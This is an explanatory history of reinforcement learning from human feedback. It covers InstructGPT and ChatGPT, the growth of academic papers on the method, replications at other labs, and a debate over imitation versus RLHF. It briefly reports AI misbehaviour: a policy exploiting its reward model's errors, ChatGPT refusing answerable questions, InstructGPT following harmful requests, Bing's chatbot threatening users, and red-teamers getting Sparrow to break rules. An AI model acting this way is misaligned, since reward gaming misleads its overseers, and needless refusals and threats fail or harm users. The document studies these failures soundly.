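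Making the model 100 times larger had helped OpenAI's customers less than a procedure that used less than a fiftieth as much computing and data as pretraining. In its announcement of the new models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI reasoned that so small a procedure could teach the model little that was new. It suggested that one way to think of the procedure was that it "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone.

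Only an organization that already had a model like GPT-3 could take advantage of this. The 60 petaflop/s-days would take 100 GPUs about six days if each sustained a tenth of a petaflop/s. Some universities could have managed that, but they could not have obtained GPT-3. Even if they had, it would not have fit on a single GPU. Its parameters alone fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, several times the memory of the largest GPUs of the time, and PPO needs additional networks and working memory.

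### Whose preferences the models learned

Ouyang and colleagues describe several groups whose preferences shaped InstructGPT, and are careful not to claim that it learned "human values". The labellers wrote and ranked the responses. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and settled difficult cases. OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts. These customers were an unusual group because, for most of the project, OpenAI picked the API's users from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which tilted the group towards those employees' networks.

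Nineteen of the labellers answered an anonymous survey. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and none were 65 or older. The team acknowledged that such a small group could not represent all the models' users. To save money, they usually had only one person label each comparison, so the data seldom showed where labellers disagreed. Even where disagreements are known, a model trained on the average preference may serve a minority badly, for example when the text is about that minority.

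During training, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final tests, they told them to do the opposite, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. They had not yet worked out when a model should refuse a request, so InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm. Ouyang and colleagues call this perhaps the model's greatest limitation.

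### What OpenAI published and what it kept

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022 and made it the default on the API. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* later appeared at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine learning conferences. The paper was unusually useful to anyone who wanted to copy the method because it gave the formulas, dataset sizes, learning rates and values of β and γ. OpenAI also published its instructions to labellers and samples of the models' outputs on public tests.

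OpenAI did not publish the models' weights, the customers' prompts, the labellers' responses or the rankings. Outsiders could pay to use InstructGPT, but they could not train it further or study its reward model. In 2019 and 2020, by contrast, OpenAI had released human judgments from its language projects. Ouyang and colleagues write that a developer can no longer stop harmful uses of a model once anyone can download it, but that an API leaves more power with the company and makes the system less transparent.

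The models that customers used also differed slightly from those in the paper. In a footnote to its announcement, OpenAI said that it had trained them on the same human feedback, but with a "similar but slightly different training method". A list of models that it later published for researchers shows that it trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, two of its main models for following instructions, to imitate responses written by labellers and model outputs that labellers had rated seven out of seven. OpenAI used human feedback to select the examples, but did not use reinforcement learning against a reward model. It did use PPO for a later model, text-davinci-003. Customers who were impressed by the earlier models were therefore not seeing the results of RLHF in the strict sense, although many people assumed they were.

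### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". There was no paper. In the post that introduced it, OpenAI (2022) said that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data:

1. For supervised fine-tuning, trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could look at suggestions from a model as they wrote the assistant's part. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.
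2. For the reward model, trainers chatted with the model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives to it, and had trainers rank them.
3. OpenAI then trained the model with PPO and repeated the process several times.

OpenAI built ChatGPT on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training in early 2022, rather than on the original GPT-3. It also trained ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests, which it had put off doing with InstructGPT. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, the number of trainers or the amount of data, so outsiders knew the method only in outline.

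The list of known problems in the same post amounts to a short criticism of RLHF. ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had no "source of truth" to check them against. Supervised training could make this worse, because the model learned to imitate answers based on what the trainer knew, even though the best answer depends on what the model knows. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. ChatGPT was also too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough and partly because of the over-optimization that Stiennon and colleagues had measured in 2020.

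Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT's launch. According to an account quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2023), many employees didn't notice it. Some of those who noticed bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Fortune (2023) and others reported that it had a million users within five days.

Estimates of ChatGPT's early growth vary. The best known, from the investment bank UBS, was 100 million monthly users in January 2023, which would have made ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported that the estimate used data from the analytics firm Similarweb, which counted about 13 million visitors a day. According to Gizmodo, UBS's figure for December was 57 million monthly users. The New York Times, citing two people with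 knowledge of the figures, reported more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day after two months. Willison considered the Times figures much more reliable, because Similarweb estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Even 30 million users is 300 times the highest guess in the betting pool.

ChatGPT had grown to about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, equal to roughly a tenth of the world's adults, according to *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT had a chat format, a free website and a newer underlying model than InstructGPT, so its popularity alone does not show how much RLHF contributed. But OpenAI had named RLHF in its launch post and credited it with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", so anyone who wondered how ChatGPT worked could read about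 the method there.

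## How large the academic wave was and when it rose

By spring 2025 the InstructGPT paper had about 13,000 citations, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). A paper can cite InstructGPT just to explain where ChatGPT came from, so the count doesn't show how many teams worked on the method.

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of RLHF papers or of citations of the 2017 paper. Several teams have counted related things, such as papers on language models or AI safety, and a few of their categories are close to RLHF. Their figures give a rough idea of how large the academic wave was and when it began.

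### What universities did before ChatGPT

Between 2017 and 2022, academics who built on OpenAI's 2017 paper mostly worked with simulated robots and games. At the University of Texas at Austin, Daniel Brown and colleagues (2019) trained agents on demonstrations ranked from worst to best. The agents often did better than the best demonstration.

Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to reduce the number of human judgments needed. Their system, PEBBLE (2021), changed the 2017 method in two ways. First, its agent explored without any reward before people judged it, which gave them more varied behavior to compare. An untrained agent moves almost at random, so people learn little from comparing clips of it. Second, PEBBLE stored the agent's old experience and recalculated its rewards whenever the reward model changed. The 2017 agents learned only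 from their latest experience, because the rewards on older experience went out of date as the reward model changed.

Most experiments of this kind still used a program as the judge. Lee, Smith, Abbeel and Anca Dragan tried to make such programs more realistic in B-Pref (2021), a set of standard tests for preference-based reinforcement learning. Some of its simulated judges made random mistakes, some skipped pairs of clips, and some gave more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning.

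There was less university work on language. AI labs quickly took up the method as they built larger language models, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). One academic project, by Jérémy Scheurer, Ethan Perez and colleagues at New York University (2022), replaced comparisons with written comments. People commented on a model's summaries, the model wrote several revisions, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revisions that best matched the comments. They reported that about 100 comments were enough to bring the summaries to roughly human level. The project used no reward model or reinforcement learning, and it depended on a model owned by OpenAI.

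### Papers on human feedback

*Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a direct count. It covers 16,979 preprints (papers that researchers post online, often before publication) from January 2018 to early September 2023 whose titles or abstracts mention language models or a well-known model such as GPT-3. Software sorted the abstracts into 40 topics by similarity of meaning. One topic, "Human Feedback & Interaction", contained 247 papers. Its share of the collection rose from 0.7% before 2023 to 2.8% in 2023, and only two topics grew faster.

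Movva and colleagues don't give yearly counts for the topic, but their percentages imply about 70 papers in the five years to the end of 2022 and about 180 in the first eight months of 2023. The monthly average therefore rose from about one to more than 20. The jump was probably less abrupt than these averages suggest, because more of the earlier papers are likely to date from 2021 and 2022 than from 2018. The topic also includes research on how people interact with language systems, some of it unrelated to RLHF, and leaves out robotics papers such as PEBBLE, which don't mention language models.

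Two later studies cover papers accepted by conferences, where computer scientists publish most of their work. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 104,482 papers from 22 conferences into 324 topics. "Preference alignment" had passed 200 papers a year by 2025, although the data for that year were incomplete. This is only about 1% of the 18,145 papers in the 2025 data, but nearly four times the average for a topic. The true number is probably higher, because each paper was assigned to a single topic, and a paper on preference learning for image generators, say, could easily fall under another one. The data can't show growth since 2020, because they include only 264 papers from that year, from five conferences on machine learning and its theory. NeurIPS, one of the five, accepted about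 1,900 papers that year.

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro examined whether AI safety researchers study harm to Black people. They used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences and pick out those mainly about AI safety. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found from 2020 to 2025, 398 were in the category "alignment training", which is close to RLHF.

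Silva and Oduro don't divide the 398 papers by year. Their totals for all safety papers were 34 in 2020, 126 in 2021 and 2022 together, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, so 85% came from 2024 and 2025. Papers on alignment training are unlikely to be much older than the rest, since safety researchers moved over this period from trying to understand models towards attacking and constraining language models. The figure of 398 also undercounts work on preference learning, because a paper that used human comparisons to improve summaries and didn't mention safety would count as general machine learning.

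A simple keyword search would be less reliable than any of these methods, because the vocabulary has changed. According to the textbook, people regularly called the method "reinforcement learning from human preferences" in the early days. A search of titles for "human feedback" would make the early field look smaller than it was, because it would miss the 2017 paper, OpenAI's first paper on language models, and PEBBLE. It could also miss papers on direct preference optimization (DPO), a 2023 method that needs no reinforcement learning. A search for "alignment" would include unrelated papers, because the word can also refer to lining up two images.

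Spelling also affects counts of how often a term appears. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2025 Venue Overview*, a page of statistics about a machine learning conference, lists "large language model" in five forms that differ only in capital letters, abbreviation or a final "s". The most common form appears 488 times, and all five together appear 1,535 times.

### The wider growth of language-model research

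The growth in papers on human feedback was part of a much larger growth in research on language models. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five leading conferences: ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning). They used titles and, where available, author-supplied keywords. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, searched 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences and used a language model to identify those about large language models from their titles and abstracts.

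| Year | All papers, five conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | Language-model papers among them | Language-model papers, 77 conferences (Xia and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,438 | under 340 | 503 |
| 2020 | 6,389 | under 340 | 1,105 |
| 2021 | 7,875 | under 340 | 1,595 |
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | 2,027 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 3,854 |
| 2024 | 14,399 | not given | 7,109 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | not covered |

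The overall growth of AI research explains only a small part of the rise. At the five conferences, the total number of papers grew 2.3 times between 2022 and 2025, while language-model papers grew at least 11 times. Their share rose from under 4% to 19%.

The two studies disagree about how large the field was before ChatGPT. For 2022, Xia and colleagues counted about six times as many papers as Khanbayov and Kurban. They searched many more conferences and also used a broader definition, which included work on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Khanbayov and Kurban counted only papers whose extracted keywords included the phrase "language model". Under the label "large language models", they found 5 papers at ACL in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Part of that increase was a change of name, since they also show that work on "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021 before the newer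 label absorbed it.

A change of name doesn't explain all of the growth. In the figures from Xia and colleagues, growth was slowing before ChatGPT, from 44% in 2021 to 27% in 2022. It then jumped to 90% in 2023 and was 84% in 2024. The field was already producing about 2,000 papers a year before that jump.

Khanbayov and Kurban's figure for 2023 may also be too high because they probably included secondary collections as well as main-track papers. They say that they included only each conference's main track, but they have 3,113 papers for ACL that year, while Silva and Oduro have 1,072. Khanbayov and Kurban's ACL total nearly doubled between 2022 and 2023, which would exaggerate the jump because ACL is the conference where language models are most common.

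Reinforcement learning, by contrast, grew every year without a sudden jump. Khanbayov and Kurban found 138 papers on it in 2017 and 1,202 in 2025. The conferences grew almost as fast, so its share of their papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%. ChatGPT did not set off a general rush into reinforcement learning, though growth did speed up in 2024 and 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that RLHF and research on reasoning contributed to the faster growth, but they did not count RLHF papers separately. RLHF papers could still have risen steeply, since a couple of hundred a year would make little difference to a total of 1,202.

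### Who joined in

Many of the people who wrote about language models in 2023 were new to the subject. Movva and colleagues checked whether each paper's first author, usually the person who did most of the work, had ever co-authored a preprint in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The share who had not rose from 41% in 2022 to 50% in 2023, the highest since 2018. Among last authors, who are often the senior researchers in charge, the share rose from 29% to 39%, so established researchers were changing subject too, not just their students.

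Of the 2,746 newcomers who were first authors in 2023, 57% had already posted preprints in other fields. About half of those earlier papers were on computer vision or machine learning. Compared with experienced authors, the newcomers had written more about software engineering, robotics and security. The other 43% had no earlier preprints, so most were probably at the start of their careers.

These figures cover all language-model research and may not hold for RLHF. Newcomers tended to apply language models to problems in their own fields, such as vision or the natural sciences. People with a background in language research wrote more about understanding, improving and evaluating the models.

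Universities produced most of the papers, and their lead grew. In Movva and colleagues' collection, 85% of papers had a university author and 32% had a company author. There were 2.3 university papers for every company paper before 2023, and 3.3 in 2023. The combined share of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3% to 13.0%. The ten institutions whose share grew most were all universities in Asia, and their combined share rose from 9.1% to 16.4%. The share of the top ten American universities stayed at about 18%. Xia and colleagues saw a similar change at conferences. Google ranked first or second every year from 2019 to 2023, but by 2024 the leaders included Tsinghua University and Zhejiang University in China, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

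None of these studies separates university papers on human feedback from company ones. If the 180 preprints from 2023 were like the rest, about 150 of them had at least one university author.

However, "university paper" is a loose category, because a professor may also work for a company and a doctoral student may write a paper during a company internship. Movva and colleagues identified institutions from the email addresses on each paper and counted joint papers as both university and company papers. Joint papers made up 55% of all company papers, and their topics were much closer to those of company-only papers than to those of university-only papers. Some of the work that counts as academic therefore followed companies' priorities.

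Strauss and colleagues handled this differently, by splitting the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half of the paper and half of its citations. But they gave each author only one employer, which hides people with two posts. They compared generative AI research from six American universities and five companies between January 2020 and March 2025:

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
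|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| OpenAI alone | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |

The universities wrote more than twice as many papers as the companies, but other researchers cited the companies' papers far more often. OpenAI's citation total should be almost three quarters higher, because the data left out citations of the InstructGPT paper. In research on safety and reliability, the companies' lead in citations came mainly from work on testing models and on alignment, a category that includes RLHF.

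### When the rise began

A paper appears months after the work on it begins, so work on some of the papers published in 2023 started before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Papers for ICLR 2023 were due in September 2022, and papers for CVPR 2023 in mid-November. The deadlines for ACL and ICML were in January 2023, less than two months after the release. Of the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, only NeurIPS, with a deadline in May, gave researchers a reasonable amount of time to start and finish a project after ChatGPT's release, and it accounted for about a quarter of the 2023 papers in their study. Much of that year's growth in language-model papers was therefore probably already under way when ChatGPT appeared, although some authors may have added the fashionable term to their titles just before submitting.

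The conference papers closest to RLHF increased later. In Silva and Oduro's collection, safety papers of all kinds rose from 1.5% of papers in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. Silva and Oduro place the turning point between 2023 and 2024, about when projects begun in the first half of 2023 would have reached conferences in large numbers.

Preprints appear sooner, and the rise in work on human feedback was visible in them by early September 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. But Movva and colleagues treat 2018 to 2022 as a single period in measuring topic growth, so their figures can't show whether the rise had already begun during 2022, after OpenAI announced InstructGPT in January.

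Research on RLHF has also spread to journals, which are slower than conferences. A survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with the textbook, lists 2026 papers on RLHF in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* and *Operations Research*.

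## The view that academics followed demonstrated results

The simplest explanation for why academics took up RLHF is that they saw it work, which made it a promising subject for research. OpenAI used it on simulated robots in 2017, the style of short passages in 2019, summaries in 2020, and almost any customer prompt in 2022. RLHF also needed little extra computation, adding less than 2% to what GPT-3 had required.

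There was also some evidence that the method captured more than the tastes of a few contractors. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labellers whose data they were trained on. Labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

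Within about 18 months of InstructGPT's announcement, three other companies had published similar results. This made it less likely that OpenAI's results depended on its own models and staff.

### Results at other laboratories

Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, came first. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers asked it for help with any text-only task and chose the better of two responses at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of the two, which gave the reward model examples of what to avoid. Anthropic skipped the stage in which a model imitates answers written by people. It updated the reward model and the policy about once a week, using judgments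 of the latest models.

Crowdworkers preferred the assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues urge caution about this figure, because the test may not represent real tasks and nobody in it was trying to make the model fail. Their results on standard language tests are more informative. OpenAI had found that RLHF made its models worse at some of these tests, but Anthropic's models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when they had no worked examples, and as well as before when they had some. RLHF on ordinary conversations even improved the programming of models that Anthropic had already fine-tuned on code.

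Anthropic also reproduced one of the method's failures. The team split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that reward model's mistakes.

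*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot with 70 billion parameters. Sparrow could search Google and show a passage from a web page alongside its answer. It learned from people's preferences and from their judgments of whether it had broken any of 23 rules, such as bans on making threats and giving financial advice. When people tried to make it break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. When Sparrow answered a factual question and cited evidence, raters found the answer plausible and the evidence convincing 78% of the time.

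DeepMind used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from OpenAI's, so success did not depend on PPO. However, reinforcement learning also made DeepMind's model more likely to rely on stereotypes when a question about people was ambiguous.

Meta's project, described in *Llama 2* (2023), was the largest. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 22 times as many as OpenAI had used for summaries in 2020, and trained five successive versions of its chat model as new comparisons arrived each week. Human raters then compared its largest chat model, which had 70 billion parameters, with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts. Meta's model won 36% of these comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. The two models were therefore about even on the tasks tested, which did not include programming or reasoning.

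The first two replications were less independent than they look. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote Anthropic's paper, had managed Christiano at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the Sparrow paper's last author, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models. The results show that people who already knew the method could make it work elsewhere, but not that outsiders could.

Meta's team was harder to convince. Many of its members had wanted to rely on supervised fine-tuning, and saw reinforcement learning as "a somewhat shadowy field for those in the NLP research community". They changed their minds when it proved highly effective for the time and money it took. This is the clearest account of results persuading researchers, but the results were Meta's own. OpenAI had been publishing on RLHF for language models since 2019, and its papers had evidently not convinced the team.

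### Why the early results drew few followers

If strong results attract researchers, academics should have taken up reinforcement learning from human feedback in large numbers sooner. OpenAI had strong results on simulated robots in 2017 and on summaries in 2020, yet university work on the method stayed small.

One reply is that the early tasks were too narrow. A better way to summarize Reddit posts matters mainly to people who study summarization, but nearly everyone in language research benefits from models that follow instructions better. Another reply is that the method became useful only with large pretrained models, which already had abilities that human feedback could bring out.

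Christiano's experience gives the second reply some support. In the discussion below *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he writes that most of the work meant to build on RLHF did not go well with GPT-3 and seems to have started working only later. He had expected methods such as debate to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but was wrong by a factor of about 100.

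Bai and colleagues compared models of different sizes and found that RLHF made the small ones much worse at standard language tests, while the larger ones lost nothing or improved. They warn that alignment research done only on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. A university group that tried RLHF on a small model in 2020 might reasonably have concluded that the method did more harm than good.

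But the smallest InstructGPT model had only 1.3 billion parameters, and labellers still preferred it to the full GPT-3. OpenAI had used models of that size for summaries two years earlier. Small models could therefore learn to produce answers people preferred, though with more side effects. On TruthfulQA, the same InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of equal size. The first reply is therefore the stronger one. The range of tasks, and the data that made this range possible, changed most between 2020 and 2022.

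Monthly counts of RLHF papers would be a good test of both replies. If academics were waiting for a general result, work on RLHF should have picked up after InstructGPT in January 2022, and again after Anthropic's paper in April and DeepMind's in September. If they were responding to ChatGPT, there should have been little change before December. Movva and colleagues' count of preprints is too coarse to show which happened. The New York University project on written comments shows that at least one academic group had moved into the area by 2022, but not that many had.

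It would also help to know whether academics with access to large models took up RLHF earlier than those without. Otherwise it is hard to tell whether researchers were unconvinced by the early results or unable to build on them.

### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT's success

Many people took ChatGPT as the demonstration that RLHF worked. Whether they were right depends on how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. Christiano argued about this in early 2023 with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where Christiano had posted his essay.

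Christiano argued that RLHF had made little commercial difference so far, even though he had led much of the work on it. Habryka, who thought the research had sped up a dangerous race between companies, argued that it had made a great deal of difference. Each had a stake in the answer, because a larger commercial effect would strengthen the case that the research had done harm.

In the essay, Christiano claims that imitation learning works nearly as well as RLHF. Habryka found this claim baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and he credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which he put at the equivalent of about $10 billion of investment in AI research.

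Habryka was wrong about the only difference, since OpenAI had built ChatGPT on a newer model than GPT-3. Christiano pointed to three others:

- OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the user, whereas earlier models were meant for developers to build on.
- It had released ChatGPT in a form that far more people could easily try.
- The public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was.

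He thought that ChatGPT would have made much the same impact if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations.

Habryka identified this as the main point of disagreement. He thought good dialogues would have been much harder to produce than comparisons. RLHF also gave a company finer control over what its chatbot said, and he believed controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that their biggest problem was that the underlying models were far weaker. He agreed that supervised fine-tuning was worse than RLHF, so they disagreed about how much worse it was.

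Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about investment than it first seemed. Habryka explained that he was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of yearly investment in AI, including spending inside large companies. Christiano then said he could probably accept that ChatGPT had raised this total by 2–5%. This left open how much of the increase was due to RLHF.

Soon afterwards, Habryka thought he had found a test. In February 2023 Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, and it insulted and threatened some users. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, RLHF was what made such a chatbot viable as a product. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix Bing's.

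This is weak evidence, partly because it rests on a guess. Bing's chatbot could also search the web, and some users published pages for it to find, a problem ChatGPT did not have. Another participant noted that Bing's chatbot often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's chatbot LaMDA did not, although neither had been trained with RLHF. That suggested Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but remained sceptical and offered to bet that more supervised training would not be enough.

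### text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003

Two of OpenAI's models allow a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with PPO. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* called text-davinci-003 a "true" RLHF model because it used PPO. According to participants in the LessWrong discussion, both models started from GPT-3.5, so the difference between them should come mostly from the later training.

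Christiano had seen direct comparisons of the two models and described the improvement as real but modest. A participant who had used OpenAI's models most days for a year agreed, saying that the big improvement came between the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002 and that the next step was "decidedly less clear". Another participant had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was plainly better on the day it came out. These are impressions from a few experienced users, and nobody in the discussion reported a controlled test.

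Even a careful test of the two models might not isolate the effect of the training method, because OpenAI warned that it might have used different data for different models. The larger step, from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, involved a new base model as well as new training, so imitation can't explain all of the improvement.

text-davinci-002 had also learned from human judgments, because OpenAI trained it on the outputs of earlier models that people had rated highest. Some participants considered this a simple kind of reinforcement learning, while others objected that it was closer to imitation. Either way, a small gap between the models would suggest that a reward model and PPO add little to a simpler use of human ratings, but it would not show that the ratings were unimportant.

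Meta's experience suggests the same thing. Meta did not use PPO until the fourth version of its chat model. For earlier versions, it generated several responses to each prompt, picked the one its reward model scored highest, and trained the model to imitate it. Meta called this RLHF, and the third version already scored higher than ChatGPT on Meta's own reward models. Those scores probably favored Meta's model, but when Meta used GPT-4 as a more neutral judge, its final version still won more than 60% of the time.

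### How far imitation can go

The strongest evidence for Christiano's side came in May 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter model from Meta's first LLaMA series on 1,000 examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Several of the researchers worked at universities, so academics were among those questioning RLHF as well as those adopting it.

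Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts and judged its responses equal to or better than text-davinci-003's 65% of the time and GPT-4's 43% of the time. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model gains almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style to use. In a separate test with a smaller model, quality stayed level even with 16 times as many examples of the same kind.

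LIMA shows that a good pretrained model needs very little further training to give answers that people like. It does not cleanly compare the two methods, because LIMA and text-davinci-003 started from different pretrained models. The 65% figure also includes ties. The researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts themselves, and although the people who wrote them were supposed to work separately from those who wrote training examples, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had been in close contact.

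LIMA was less reliable in conversations and on malicious prompts. Its training data contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations it stopped following the user's request within three exchanges. Adding 30 example conversations reduced failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. LIMA responded safely to only six of ten prompts with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues say that LIMA is less robust than commercial models, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can easily lead to a poor answer. They add that writing good examples takes a lot of effort and would be hard to scale.

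DeepMind's tests of Sparrow compare the methods more fairly, since all the versions started from the same pretrained model. The supervised version imitated responses that people had preferred and that broke no rules. DeepMind also tested each version with reranking, in which the model writes several responses and the reward models choose which one to show. The table gives the share of answers with evidence that raters found both plausible and supported:

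| Training | Without reranking | Best of eight responses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 70% | 71% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 76% |
| Reinforcement learning | 68% (best of two) | 78% |

With eight responses to choose from, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning by only two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Reranking with the reward models made a bigger difference, improving the supervised version by 19 points. Without reranking eight responses, reinforcement learning looks much better than supervised fine-tuning, but it had two responses to choose from and the supervised version had only one. Glaese and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is still more practical in one respect, because it takes a lot of computation during training but adds none to each answer, while reranking has to generate and score every extra response.

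These figures cover only one aspect of quality. When Glaese and colleagues looked at general preferences and rule-breaking together, combining reinforcement learning with reranking did best.

Meta's team went furthest in weighing the value of written answers against that of comparisons. Like Zhou and colleagues, they found that quality mattered more than quantity in supervised training. They set aside millions of examples from other sources and stopped collecting their own after 27,540. They then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as the ones people had written, so it made more sense to pay people to compare answers than to write them.

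The team offered two reasons why comparisons kept helping. Annotators vary in how well they write, and a model that imitates them also learns their bad answers. Imitation also limits the model to what the best annotators can write, whereas people can recognize a good answer they could not have written. As Meta collected more comparisons and trained new versions, the worst answers gradually disappeared.

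One participant in Christiano and Habryka's discussion guessed that RLHF was only modestly better at producing good responses but much better at preventing bad ones. This may explain why the evidence seems to favor both of them. LIMA's typical answers were good, but it failed often, and Meta saw such failures decline with RLHF. If the guess is right, a test of average quality would miss much of RLHF's benefit. A ChatGPT trained only on good dialogues would then probably have impressed people in its first week, as Christiano thought, but it might have been harder to keep open to millions of users, many of whom were trying to make it misbehave.

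Neither these nor OpenAI's own experiments gave both methods the same amount of human work. A fair test would also have to measure the worst responses, not just the typical ones.

### Evidence about a method and evidence about a product

By the time ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had published papers showing large improvements from human feedback. The evidence that reinforcement learning was the best way to use this feedback was much weaker. Still, the published results were strong enough to justify academics' interest, since a method can be worth studying without being the best available.

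ChatGPT added very little to this evidence, because OpenAI released no version without RLHF for comparison. Academics who took up RLHF because of ChatGPT were therefore responding mainly to a product, though the method they worked on came from the earlier papers.

The events of 2023 fit this reading. In May, LIMA suggested that fine-tuning on a thousand good examples might be nearly enough, and in July Meta reported that comparisons had been far more useful than its team expected. A researcher who followed only the evidence could have chosen either approach that summer. Work on human feedback kept growing, though the disagreement may have been part of the attraction, since an open question that many people care about is a good subject for a paper.

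## The view that academics followed open data, models and software

To do RLHF on a language model, a university group needs comparisons to train on, a capable model it can modify, and code that runs on its hardware. Academics may have taken up the method when these became free to download, regardless of what they thought of companies' results or products.

People trying to open up the field complained of shortages at the time. In December 2022 Hugging Face knew of only one large preference dataset for general language models, Anthropic's, and thought that academic labs probably couldn't afford to collect their own. Ten months later, in *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) wrote that leading companies had widely adopted learning from feedback but that developers of open models scarcely used it, mainly for lack of data. They had a reason to stress the shortage, because they were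 releasing a dataset, but the prices and memory requirements of the period largely support their account.

### Early code

OpenAI released the code for its first language-model experiments in September 2019, under the permissive MIT licence. It also released the labellers' judgments and some trained models, but not its tools for collecting judgments. According to the code's documentation, archived by the open-source software tracker Ecosyste.ms, OpenAI had tested the released code only on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The paper's results came from a model six times as large.

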